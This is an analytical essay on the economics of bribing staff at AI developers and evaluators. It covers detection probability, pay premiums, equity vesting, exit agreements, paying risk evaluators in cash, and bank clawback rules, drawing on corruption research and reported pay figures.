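A company can watch its staff closely and still have a low p. In Olken's experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, some villages knew that government auditors would check their spending, while the others faced a 4% chance of an audit. The audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, but roughly 19% of the money still disappeared. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural failings, such as poor receipts, which would not support a prosecution. An AI company that logs every file its staff open may likewise know that an engineer read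 a document but be unable to show that anyone paid for it.

The real value of F is also hard to estimate. In a 2026 case against a group of Silicon Valley engineers, the Justice Department said each trade-secret count carried a maximum fine of $250,000, on top of any prison term. Abdulrahman Alfozan faces the same maximum fine, according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). Sentences can be far below the maximum, as Linwei Ding's was. His restitution and fine came to about $214,000, so F would reach $1 million in a case like his only if the defendant would have paid roughly $800,000 to avoid the prison term and criminal record.

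### What AI staff, evaluators and officials earn

Pay at the leading developers is high and has risen quickly. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Search and Knowledge Post-Training*, a 2026 job listing, offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year. Another Anthropic listing offers the same range plus equity. In January 2026, Anthropic advertised one engineering role at $280,000 to $425,000, and a later copy of that listing showed the higher range. Alfozan received a $2.2 million equity grant on top of his salary when he joined OpenAI, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

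A pay rise of that size doesn't necessarily make anyone harder to bribe. If rival developers raise salaries by the same amount, the engineer's next best job also pays more, and the premium over that job stays the same. New share grants do give an engineer more to lose, because an engineer who leaves forfeits any unvested shares.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pays almost as much as AI developers. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies and a retirement match, but no shares. Reposted adverts from 2026 include a senior research post at METR for $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. METR's advert for *Member of Technical Staff* offers $286,000 to $503,000, and its advert for *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers $328,000 to $579,000. These evaluators earn far more than most people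 but may still have little or no pay premium, since many could earn at least as much at a developer.

Government pay is much lower. Most offers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, only £68,770 is base salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary, or about £20,000 a year, to a pension. The EU AI Office hires many of its technical specialists as contract agents, whose basic pay starts far below €100,000. The General Schedule, which sets pay for most white-collar US federal staff, was capped at $195,200 in 2025.

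| Employer and role | Pay a year, before shares | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer | $500,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, engineer (Alfozan) | $385,000 | $2.2 million grant |
| METR, technical staff | $286,000–$503,000 | None listed |
| METR, security engineer | $328,000–$579,000 | None listed |
| AISI, technical staff | Mostly £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| US federal staff on the General Schedule | Up to $195,200 (2025) | No |

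An official's lower salary does not mean that they can be bribed with a proportionally smaller sum. Someone who turns down $500,000 at a developer to work for a government institute presumably values something else about the job, such as its purpose or influence. They would lose that too if they lost the job, so a full estimate of L would include it. Pay scales don't capture this loss, and it disappears if the official becomes disillusioned.

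A pension deters only if the official would forfeit it. If a dismissed official keeps the whole pension, it adds to L only the contributions the employer would have made in later years. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the same reasoning to American police officers, whose retirement savings may be the largest asset an employer could threaten to take away.

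### When the payment is future business

An auditing firm can face the same calculation even when no one offers it a bribe. *Firm corruption in the presence of an auditor* (Dietrich, McHardy and Sharma, 2010) models a client that pays for a compulsory audit and also spends a fixed share of its profit on consultancy from the same auditor. If the auditor reports wrongdoing, the client pays a fine, which reduces its profit and so the amount it spends on consultancy.

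The auditor does better by staying silent when the consultancy income it would lose by reporting exceeds p/(1 − p) times its own penalty, plus an allowance for the cost of concealment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the client would pay a $100 million fine and spends 5% of its profit on consultancy, so the auditor would lose $5 million by reporting. If p is 0.3 and concealment costs nothing, a penalty below about $11.7 million would not deter the auditor. Raising the client's fine gives the client more reason to comply, but it also increases the auditor's loss from reporting and so its incentive to stay silent.

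### Why pay alone cannot outbid a state

Stolen files can be worth far more than the person selling them stands to lose. xAI's lawsuit against Li alleged that the files he took could save OpenAI and other competitors billions of dollars in research and years of work, according to The San Francisco Standard. xAI has reason to exaggerate the files' value, but even a saving of $1 billion would be more than 500 times the invented engineer's $1.8 million threshold. With a detection probability of 0.9, the threshold would be $37.8 million, still less than 4% of that saving.

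If a state offered $100 million and the detection probability were 0.3, an engineer with no moral objection would refuse only if L and F together came to at least $233 million. No employer can put that much at stake for each member of staff. At a detection probability of 0.9, the required total is $11 million. Some senior researchers might hold shares worth that much, but few companies could expect to catch and punish nine in ten of the people who sell what they know.

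Pay is also an inefficient defence because the employer must pay everyone with access, while the briber needs only one of them. At a detection probability of 0.3, raising the threshold by $1 million requires another $2.33 million per person in pay or premium that they would lose if caught. For 1,000 people that would cost $2.33 billion, and the briber could offset it by adding $1 million to a single offer.

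Becker and Stigler proposed that the employer recover the cost of higher wages by charging new staff an entry fee equal to the premium they would later earn, so that honest workers received only the market wage overall. With a large enough fee, the employer could deter bribery while checking very rarely. But Olken points out that an employer holding such large fees would be tempted to dismiss people without cause. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* describes a similar result from Becker's earlier work, that the cheapest deterrent combines a tiny chance of detection with an enormous punishment, and examines why employers nevertheless spend so much on monitoring. One reason is that workers cannot lose more than they have. Unvested shares work somewhat like an entry fee, but few engineers will hold enough of them to match the largest bribe a state might offer.

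States can also change the other terms. A government that offers an engineer safe passage, a new job and protection from extradition removes most of F and much of L. Under the model, a modest payment would then be enough for someone with no scruples. A rival company could offer a job but not protection from extradition.

States may not pay $100 million, because a sensible buyer pays just enough to persuade the seller, and less if the goods might be fake, incomplete or soon out of date. Vladimiro Montesinos had a state's resources when he bribed much of Peru's establishment as its secret-police chief, but he did not pay everyone the same amount. Olken and Pande describe his records, which included signed contracts. Politicians received between $3,000 and $50,000 a month and judges similar amounts, while one television station received as much as $1.5 million.

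The number of possible sellers also affects the price of a bribe. In a model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which Olken and Pande summarise, officials who can each grant the same permit compete and drive the bribe down. If an applicant needs two different permits from two officials, the total bribe goes up. By the same logic, model weights that any of hundreds of engineers can copy alone should be cheaper to buy than weights that no one can copy without a colleague's approval.

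### Where the model falls short

Olken and Pande find fairly robust evidence that corrupt officials respond to monitoring and punishment broadly as the theory predicts, although many switch to other forms of corruption. The formula is more useful for ranking risks than for predicting what a particular person will do, partly because it treats every dollar as equally valuable. Someone facing a medical bill or the loss of their home may value quick cash far above its face value. If the hypothetical engineer valued it at three times face value, the threshold would fall from $1.8 million to $0.6 million. Unvested shares are little help in such an emergency because the holder can't spend them yet. The higher levels of UK security vetting include a check on finances partly for this reason, but AISI requires vetting only for some roles. However, a cautious person who fears prison would demand a larger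 bribe than the formula suggests.

Bribers also rarely make one large offer. Ahmad Abouammo's Saudi contact started with a watch, and prosecutors said the contact gave him "a shopping list" of Twitter users to track, according to BusinessLIVE's *US trial begins of former Twitter staffer said to be a spy* (2022).

The model can show why starting with a small favour is effective. Suppose a first favour exposes the engineer to a 20% chance of punishment and a second raises it to 30%. An engineer who priced both correctly would demand $1.05 million for the first and $0.75 million for the second, a total of $1.8 million. But an engineer who thinks the first favour is harmless might do it for a watch. The engineer has then already taken on much of the risk, and the briber needs to pay only about $0.6 million for the second favour. The briber can also threaten to reveal the first favour, so refusing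 the second no longer keeps the engineer safe.

Small payments also show that the briber pays, which matters because an insider cannot sue over an unpaid bribe. If the engineer thinks there is only a 50% chance of being paid, the threshold doubles to $3.6 million. Established intelligence services may find it easier to make credible promises than an anonymous criminal on a messaging app, and paying in instalments protects both sides.

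Some people would refuse any sum, so their M in the formula is effectively infinite, although a single refusal cannot prove it. The Tesla employee who turned down $1 million may have been honest, afraid of being caught, or both. Even someone with no moral objection and no pay to lose would refuse that offer if the penalty were equivalent to $1 million and they thought the probability of detection was above 0.5.

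Moral costs differ between groups as well as individuals. *Bribes and Bureaucracy Size* (2022) cites a study of United Nations diplomats in New York, which found that those from more corrupt countries committed more parking violations. Diplomatic immunity meant unpaid tickets carried little penalty, so conscience and habit had more influence. The study compared averages across countries, so it cannot show whether a particular engineer would take a bribe. An employer also cannot rely on the average conscience of its staff, because a briber will look for someone less scrupulous than average. Olken and Pande add that people with few scruples may seek out jobs where bribes are available.

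Olken also gives a version of the model in which the chance of detection falls as more colleagues become corrupt. If one person in ten is corrupt, a bribe must be nine times the value of the job's pay premium to tempt another. If half are corrupt, a bribe equal to the premium is enough. A small audit team in which several people already take favours could therefore be much cheaper to corrupt than you would expect from its salaries, and a short crackdown might have lasting effects.

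Some people may act for reasons other than money. For someone who believes that a leak would serve their country or prevent a disaster, M is negative, because keeping quiet troubles their conscience. The invented engineer would act without payment if that belief were worth more to them than the expected loss of $1.26 million. A pay rise might delay someone acting from loyalty, as Alfozan's alleged wish to wait for his stock to vest suggests, but it would not remove their reason to act.

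## Does higher pay make people harder to bribe?

Higher pay has made people harder to bribe in some studies. In others it made no difference, and on Ghana's highways police took larger bribes after a pay rise. The bribe formula predicts some of this variation, because a pay rise deters only people who think they might lose the extra pay. The studies looked at public officials or volunteers playing similar roles, and none involves an AI company.

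### Comparisons between countries

In *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation*, Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) published what they believed was the first estimate of how civil-service pay affects corruption. Using data on low-income countries, they found less corruption where civil servants earned more relative to other workers, after controlling for many other differences. In a 2002 version of the study, an increase of one to two points in the ratio of civil-service to manufacturing pay was associated with a one-point improvement in a corruption index. To eradicate corruption through pay alone, a government would have to pay civil servants three to seven times the manufacturing wage.

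That multiple is an extrapolation. *Fair Salaries and the Moral Costs of Corruption* (Abbink, 2002) points out that the data contained no examples of high public-sector salaries. Corruption may also cause low pay. *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 1997) acknowledged that corrupt countries often have weak budgets, and that their governments may pay officials less because they assume the officials already live off bribes.

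Later research is inconclusive. *Money matters*, which uses newer data on more countries, also links higher relative wages to less corruption. But *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies that found no significant effect. A simulation published by the Center for Global Development suggests that findings differ partly because the effect depends on how well officials are already paid and how unequal their wages are. In the simulation, doubling public servants' pay in Albania without changing the spread of wages would cut the country's corruption score from 0.74 to 0.52, about the level of Italy. Elsewhere, higher pay could reduce corruption much less or even increase it.

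### Pay rises with and without checks

Research that follows changes in monitoring is more informative than national averages. The 33 hospitals run by the city of Buenos Aires each bought their own supplies, and in September 1996 the city's health department began monitoring the prices they paid (Mera, Weinschelbaum and Schargrodsky, *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina*). A buyer who overpays for a basic product may be taking a kickback from the supplier, so *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) used the prices of basic, uniform products to measure corruption.

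Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown, then rose but stayed 10% below their original level. Higher wages had no effect on prices while buyers could expect the closest scrutiny, but did lower them later, when scrutiny was at an intermediate level. Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimate that a 10% higher wage went with prices more than 2% lower (an elasticity above 0.20).

This seems to contradict the bribe formula, in which pay matters more as detection becomes more likely. Intense scrutiny had probably already deterred most buyers, so higher pay had few left to deter. The evidence is indirect, though. Buyers can overpay out of laziness, and the crackdown changed auditing but not wages, so better-paid buyers may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to pay.

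In *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility*, Van Veldhuizen (2012) varied both wages and monitoring in a laboratory experiment. He put 160 participants, mostly students, into pairs for 25 rounds. In each pair, a "citizen" could offer money to an "official", who could accept it and then choose an option that benefited the citizen but took 30 cents from a charity. In the monitored sessions, each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose what they had earned. Low-wage officials in those sessions earned an average of about €9.40 from the game, and high-wage officials about €14.20.

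The table shows the average share of offered bribes that officials accepted in the last 15 rounds, once they had learned the game.

| Chance of disqualification | Low wage | High wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% for each accepted bribe | 91% | 38% |
| None | 97% | 79% |

The higher wage reduced acceptance of bribes by 53 percentage points with monitoring but by only 18 without it. It had less effect on whether officials then harmed the charity. With monitoring, high-wage officials chose the harmful option 27 percentage points less often, a result of borderline statistical significance. Without monitoring, the difference was four points.

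Fear of losing money cannot explain much of this. Accepting a bribe cost a low-wage official about three cents in expected earnings and a high-wage official about four, while the average offer was around ten cents. Van Veldhuizen suggests that even token monitoring signals that taking the money is wrong. In a questionnaire afterwards, high-wage officials reported caring more about the charity if they had played with monitoring. But low-wage officials accepted almost every bribe with or without monitoring, so removing it could hardly have raised their acceptance rate. The monitored figures also come from only 27 pairs.

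Ghana doubled police salaries on 1 July 2010, partly to stop officers taking bribes on the roads, but did not add enforcement. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang studied the result in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, a 2016 working paper. They used records in which long-haul truck drivers wrote down every delay and payment between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The records covered 2,147 trucks and 34,869 stops in Ghana, and an expert had checked that each truck's papers were in order.

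The researchers compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers, who received no such rise. Relative to customs officers, police spent 19% longer pressing for a bribe after the pay rise, and the average payment at each stop rose by about 25%, or roughly 25 US cents on an average bribe of just under a dollar. Police also let 19% of trucks through without payment, up from 10%. But they stopped each truck more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes per trip as before.

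The 25% figure may partly reflect the behaviour of customs officers, who took smaller bribes after July 2010, rather than that of the police. Police and customs bribes had also followed different trends in some earlier years. However, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found a similar increase when they added officials in Burkina Faso to the comparison, and no effect when they reran the analysis as if the pay rise had happened a year earlier. Even if police bribes were already rising, doubling salaries did not bring them down.

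*Pay for honesty*, a brief on Latin American hospitals from the anti-corruption research centre U4, concludes that higher wages are unlikely to reduce corruption where officials generally go unpunished, and recommends combining them with basic audits and prosecution. U4's *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption* reports that publishing the prices hospitals pay can reduce overpayment, but that information alone is also not enough if the people responsible face no risk of punishment.

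### Status, richer peers and who applies

Weak enforcement explains why higher pay might not reduce bribes, but not why it would increase them. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the pay rise changed how much Ghanaian police officers expected to earn. They credit the idea to an Accra taxi driver, who told them that the new salary made officers more important, and that important people needed higher incomes.

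In their model, officers have a target income and dislike falling short of it more than they enjoy exceeding it. To use invented numbers, an officer who earns 100 a month and feels entitled to 150 would need 50 in bribes to close the gap. If the salary doubles to 200 but the target rises to 300, the gap grows to 100. A pay rise reduces bribery in this model only if the target rises by less than the salary. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers could not test it because they could not observe officers' targets. They also considered demands from officers' relatives and hopes of promotion, but thought neither was likely to account for the whole increase.

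A rival theory holds that people take bribes only until their total income seems fair, so an adequate salary would stop them. What seems fair may depend on what others earn. Abbink tested one form of this idea with 12 pairs of players in each of two versions of a bribery game. He kept the official's pay the same and changed the pay of "workers", bystanders who lost money whenever the official did what the briber wanted. In one version the workers earned less than any official could, and in the other they earned more. If officials cared about being fair to the workers, they should have behaved better when the workers were poor. They chose the corrupt option 34% of the time with poor workers and 36% of the time with rich ones. That difference is not meaningful, but such a small experiment could have missed a modest effect.

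Van Veldhuizen set the low wage equal to the briber's income and the high wage above it. He argues that officials compare themselves with the person offering the money, not with a bystander, and that this is why he found an effect and Abbink did not. That is plausible, but Van Veldhuizen also raised the official's own pay and Abbink did not, so comparing the two experiments cannot show whether officials were responding to how their pay compared with the briber's or just to having more money.

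Other experiments that van Veldhuizen reviews also had conflicting results. Armantier and Boly hired people to grade homework and put a bribe in one set. Higher pay made the graders less corruptible, but the effect was statistically significant only in the laboratory version and with many controls. Azfar and Nelson found that higher wages reduced corruption among players acting as a government executive but not among those acting as attorney general. In Jacquemet's game, better-paid officials were more corrupt, possibly because corruption cost them money and they could more easily afford it.

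Pay might also change who takes a job. Abbink cites the argument that low public salaries attract only incompetent or dishonest applicants. These studies provide little evidence on this, because Van Veldhuizen assigned people to their roles at random, and the Ghanaian records end about two years after the pay rise, when many serving officers would have been hired at the old salary. Short studies will underestimate the benefits of better pay if it slowly attracts more honest recruits, and will miss a drawback if it attracts people who care mainly about money.

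### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that higher pay deters bribery when it is combined with monitoring. Evidence for this comes from both a real purchasing system and a controlled experiment, and the theory behind it doesn't assume that salaries are low. A company that raises engineers' pay but never investigates unusual access to its files should expect little protection from the raise.

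Van Veldhuizen's experiment doesn't show how much monitoring is needed to deter large bribes, because its officials responded to a 0.3% chance of disqualification when the bribe was about ten cents. Under the bribe formula, a 0.3% chance of losing $3.2 million in future pay and shares would deter an engineer without scruples only from taking bribes of less than about $10,000. Token monitoring might still remind honest staff of their duty to the company, but nobody has tested whether that reminder would be effective against an offer of several million dollars.

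Large bribes weaken the case for relying on wages. According to the International Monetary Fund's summary of the 1997 paper, if officials simply weigh the gains from corruption against the losses, wages are of secondary importance because potential bribes dwarf them. The case is also weaker when a bribe is paid only once. A police officer who takes a dollar from each truck runs a small risk every time and must keep the job to keep collecting, whereas an engineer who sells a copy of the model weights once has no further use for the job as a source of bribes.

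The Ghanaian results are a poor guide to how often AI staff would seek bribes. Police could stop a truck whose papers were in order and demand money to let it continue, whereas an engineer has to find a buyer or wait for one. The possible effect of status on the size of bribes is more relevant. If highly paid researchers expect larger bribes, criminals with small budgets may target someone else, but the higher price would deter a foreign government much less. Nobody has shown that well-paid professionals respond to a raise as Ghana's police apparently did.

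Comparison with richer peers could affect evaluators and officials more than engineers. A technical specialist at the UK AI Security Institute on £145,000 may work with people at a developer who earn several times as much. If van Veldhuizen is right that people compare themselves with whoever is offering the money, that gap could make a payment from the developer feel more justified. His evidence comes mostly from experiments in which students played for about half an hour for a few euros. Many people at the institute chose the work knowing what developers pay, so the gap may bother them less. Engineers also have richer peers, a few of whom have received offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but no experiment has examined comparisons at that level of income.

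It is also unclear how pay affects who applies to work in AI. A very high salary might attract people who are more responsive to outside offers. A lower one might attract people who are committed to the work, but it could also drive away good candidates and leave an institute with staff who have fewer alternatives. Researchers would need to follow recruits for years to find out, and these studies of officials provide little evidence.

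The research applies better to contractors than to engineers. *Money matters* discusses the argument that officials who cannot live on their wages must find other income, which hardly applies to someone earning $500,000 a year but may apply to an outsourced support worker or a cleaner. The Coinbase contractors who allegedly sold photographs of customer accounts for $200 each had much more in common with Ghana's police than with AI researchers, because each payment was small and they could sell again the next day. The evidence for raising pay at an AI company is strongest for workers like these, provided the company also checks which records they open.

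## Does paying staff in company shares reduce or increase the risk?

Paying staff in shares can either reduce or increase the risk. An employee who would lose unvested shares on dismissal has more to lose if caught taking a bribe. But that employee also loses money if a safety warning delays a release and the share price falls. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the shares have vested and whether the employee has sold them.

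### How AI companies build pay

An engineer at a frontier AI developer usually receives a salary and a grant of shares that vests over several years. Under the schedule common among technology companies, a quarter vests after one year, known as the cliff, and the rest vests gradually over the next three. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives the example of a 20,000-share grant. Someone who leaves after 11 months gets none of the shares, while someone who leaves after two years keeps 10,000. The grant may be restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, or options, which let the employee buy shares at a fixed price.

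Competition for researchers has shortened the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut it from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares. The change only modestly reduces the pay that staff stand to lose. On a four-year schedule with monthly vesting and no cliff, someone dismissed after 11 months would still lose about three-quarters of the grant.

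OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in share-based pay in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). Executives depend on shares even more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received nearly $18 million in 2025, mostly in share awards and options, with a salary of $654,167, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Companies also pay retention bonuses. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving bonuses to many of its researchers and engineers, worth millions of dollars for the most sought-after. OpenAI would pay the bonuses quarterly over two years, and staff could choose cash, shares or a mixture. Someone dismissed in the first year would lose the remaining instalments, so these bonuses are forfeitable pay too.

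Staff at a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so developers arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from employees. OpenAI's staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026, according to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026). *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion before that last sale.

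### What a public listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company priced them at $83. Most of its restricted stock units required both four years of service and a public listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The listing met the second condition, but many staff still have years to serve.

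Those staff now have a great deal to lose. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that 1.03 billion shares were promised to people who had not yet completed the required service. At $83 each, the shares were worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Early and senior staff probably hold far more than the average and recent recruits far less. If an engineer with $16 million to lose faced the same 30% chance of detection and $1 million penalty as the invented engineer in the earlier example, the smallest bribe worth taking would be about $7.3 million.

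Much of that protection comes from the rise in Anthropic's share price and could disappear if the price fell. The company valued its shares at $17.66 at the end of 2025, so the same unvested grant was worth more than four times as much at the listing price.

According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results. After that, most will have to use trading plans, in which they set the number of shares, price and date in advance. Many will have to wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. A wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff told Business Insider that the plans would let executives discuss sensitive financial information with employees more openly.

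The plans make it harder for employees to trade on what they know. But more employees may then have early news to sell, and anyone who buys it can now bet against Anthropic's shares directly.

OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing timing and AI safety. Ryan expects one in 2027 in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. A listing would let staff sell vested shares more often than occasional tender offers do, so some would have less money tied up in the company.

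### A deterrent to theft and a reason for silence

| What the employee holds | Lost on dismissal? | Loses value if a warning hurts the share price? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | Yes | Yes |
| Vested shares, not yet sold | Usually not | Yes |
| Cash from shares already sold | No | No |
| Promised cash, not yet paid | Yes, if the contract says so | No |

Vested shares that an employee has not sold are the worst of these holdings for security. The employer usually can't take them back from an employee who steals, so they do little to deter theft. But the employee still gains from good news about the company and loses from bad, which is a reason to keep quiet about problems. Selling the shares removes that reason without restoring the deterrent. Xuechen Li had already sold xAI shares when he allegedly copied the company's files, and Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly wanted his OpenAI stock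 to vest before he left.

A safety tester who holds $5 million of shares and thinks a warning would cut the share price by 10% would expect to lose $500,000 by reporting a danger, even if nobody offers a bribe. This conflict of interest also makes a bribe cheaper for anyone who wants the danger hidden, because the tester already has a reason to say nothing. A tester dismissed for speaking up could also lose any unvested shares.

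Owning shares can sometimes encourage staff to warn about a flaw in a model. If the flaw could ruin the company after release, an employee who plans to hold shares for ten years has a financial reason to get it fixed now, while one who expects to sell within a few months has much less reason. But even the long-term holder can lose no more than the shares are worth, however much the model harms other people.

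Some evidence from accounting fraud suggests that share-based pay discourages staff from reporting wrongdoing. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal studied US companies accused of misstating their accounts. During the alleged misreporting, these companies granted more stock options to ordinary staff than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. This doesn't prove that the options kept people quiet, since companies may grant them for other reasons, but it is what we would expect if they did.

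The prospect of forfeiting shares doesn't silence everyone. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over his fears about AI, after four months at the company and two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a financial interest in the industry. We can't count the people who had similar worries and stayed quiet.

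### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also threaten to take back shares that had already vested. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and barred them from disclosing that promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

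Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published extracts from the papers of the holding company that managed staff equity. The papers, which Altman had signed in 2023, gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

Later in May, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Access to tender offers was a separate concern, because shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI would let former staff sell on the same terms as current staff. Former staff could take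 part in the 2026 sale.

The effect of a forfeiture clause depends on what triggers it, which matters for any company that wants to use one against bribery. Cancelling shares after proven theft deters theft, but OpenAI's clause penalized criticism, so it gave former employees who might otherwise have spoken freely a large financial reason to stay silent.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) proposes that AI companies pay cash instead of shares to the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Scholl argues that nearly all of these employees receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably fall in value if their employer stopped releasing models, so they risk losing huge sums by warning that a model is unsafe.

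Anthropic already applies a similar principle to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust will have the power to elect a majority of the board and is meant to consist of "financially disinterested" trustees. But the trustees depend on information from company staff, who may own shares.

Scholl's readers first objected to the cost. One estimated that a mid-level engineer at a large AI company earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds in shares, so paying 1,000 people cash instead of shares would cost around $600 million a year. Others replied that the proposal covered only the few staff who assess risk, and that a successful company can sell shares to investors and pay its staff with the proceeds.

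A small team would cost far less. On the same pay estimate, each evaluator's shares are worth roughly $570,000 a year, so a team of 20 would need about $11 million a year in extra cash. Matching OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in share-based pay would raise that to $30 million. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The harder problem is that shares may rise in value after the company grants them. An evaluator who accepted $570,000 in cash instead of shares at the end of 2025 would have seen colleagues' equivalent grants grow to about $2.7 million by Anthropic's listing. Good evaluators might move to teams that still received shares. But even promising each of its 20 evaluators $16 million over four years would cost the company about $80 million a year, which a developer with Anthropic's revenue could afford.

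A second objection was about commitment. One reader worried that people paid up front would have less stake in how things turned out. Another, who favoured cash pay overall, set out the argument that evaluators who give up valuable shares to issue a warning show that they mean it. Coxon's resignation supports this argument to some extent, since the lost equity became part of the story. The reply was that a company should act on the estimated risk, ideally under rules it had set in advance, regardless of how much the person who gave the warning lost by it. The second reader agreed but doubted that companies' risk procedures worked that well.

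Readers also disagreed about who would count as an evaluator. Scholl thought company leaders and safety staff were the most obvious to include. Another reader would have been more comfortable if no technical or policy staff held shares, but thought that might cost too much. A narrow definition leaves out engineers who spot a problem first and managers who can overrule the evaluators, while a broad one costs more and makes it harder for people to move between safety work and other teams. The company would have to write down who decides on a release, which one reader thought it should do anyway.

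Paying evaluators in cash will also achieve little if executives ignore their warnings because a rival is about to launch. Paying executives in cash too would help only partly, because they also care about their position and the company's success. Altman had no shares in OpenAI and a salary of $76,000 in February 2026, according to Fortune, but OpenAI was still competing hard.

One reader suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then awarding a huge prize. Others pointed out that this would exclude people without other income, and that underpaid workers may well be getting money from someone else. Unpaid evaluators would therefore be easy targets for bribes. Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. It would reward caution better than ordinary shares, but it would also create a reason to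 bribe whoever decided whether the condition had been met.

The discussion largely missed that Scholl's proposal would also make evaluators cheaper to bribe, because replacing unvested shares with an ordinary monthly salary removes pay that they could forfeit. With the same invented detection probability and penalty as before, an evaluator with no pay at stake would accept a bribe of about $430,000. If the company held back three years of the replacement cash, about $1.7 million, the minimum bribe would rise to about $1.2 million. Deferred cash would deter bribery without tying the evaluator's pay to the share price, provided that managers could not cancel it because they disliked a finding.

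Evaluators who already own shares would also need to sell them. Anthropic's restrictions on share sales could make that slow unless the company made an exception.

### What banks have tried

Banks have used deferred pay for similar reasons since the 2008 financial crisis. In Britain, senior bankers and others who take large risks must wait years for part of their bonuses. If the bank discovers misconduct, it can cancel what it has not yet paid. It can also demand the return of money already paid (clawback) for at least seven years after awarding the bonus. Regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bankers in 2025, partly to help British banks compete for staff.

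Cancelling an unpaid bonus is much easier than recovering a paid one. Wells Fargo did both after its staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, gave up $41 million of unvested shares in 2016, and the bank clawed back another $28 million in 2017. An AI engineer who has sold secrets to a foreign government might move abroad with the proceeds, and the employer would then struggle to collect anything. California law also limits employers' ability to take back wages they have paid, so a developer there would need to write clawback terms carefully into its share grants and might still face a challenge in court.

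Listing on a stock exchange subjects a company to only a narrow clawback requirement. US rules require companies on the main exchanges to recover some executive pay after correcting serious errors in their accounts. The rules don't cover ordinary engineers, and they exclude shares that vest only because an executive stays in the job. A false safety finding would not trigger them unless it led to such a correction.

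Studies of these measures mostly concern accounting and risk-taking, so they are indirect evidence about bribes. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Firm-Initiated Clawback Provisions on Earnings Quality and Auditor Behavior*, found that US companies restated their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting clawback. But their later work found that managers at these companies shifted to other ways of making profits look better, such as cutting research spending. Similarly, if an AI company threatened clawback only for copying files, an insider could pass on the same knowledge in conversation instead.

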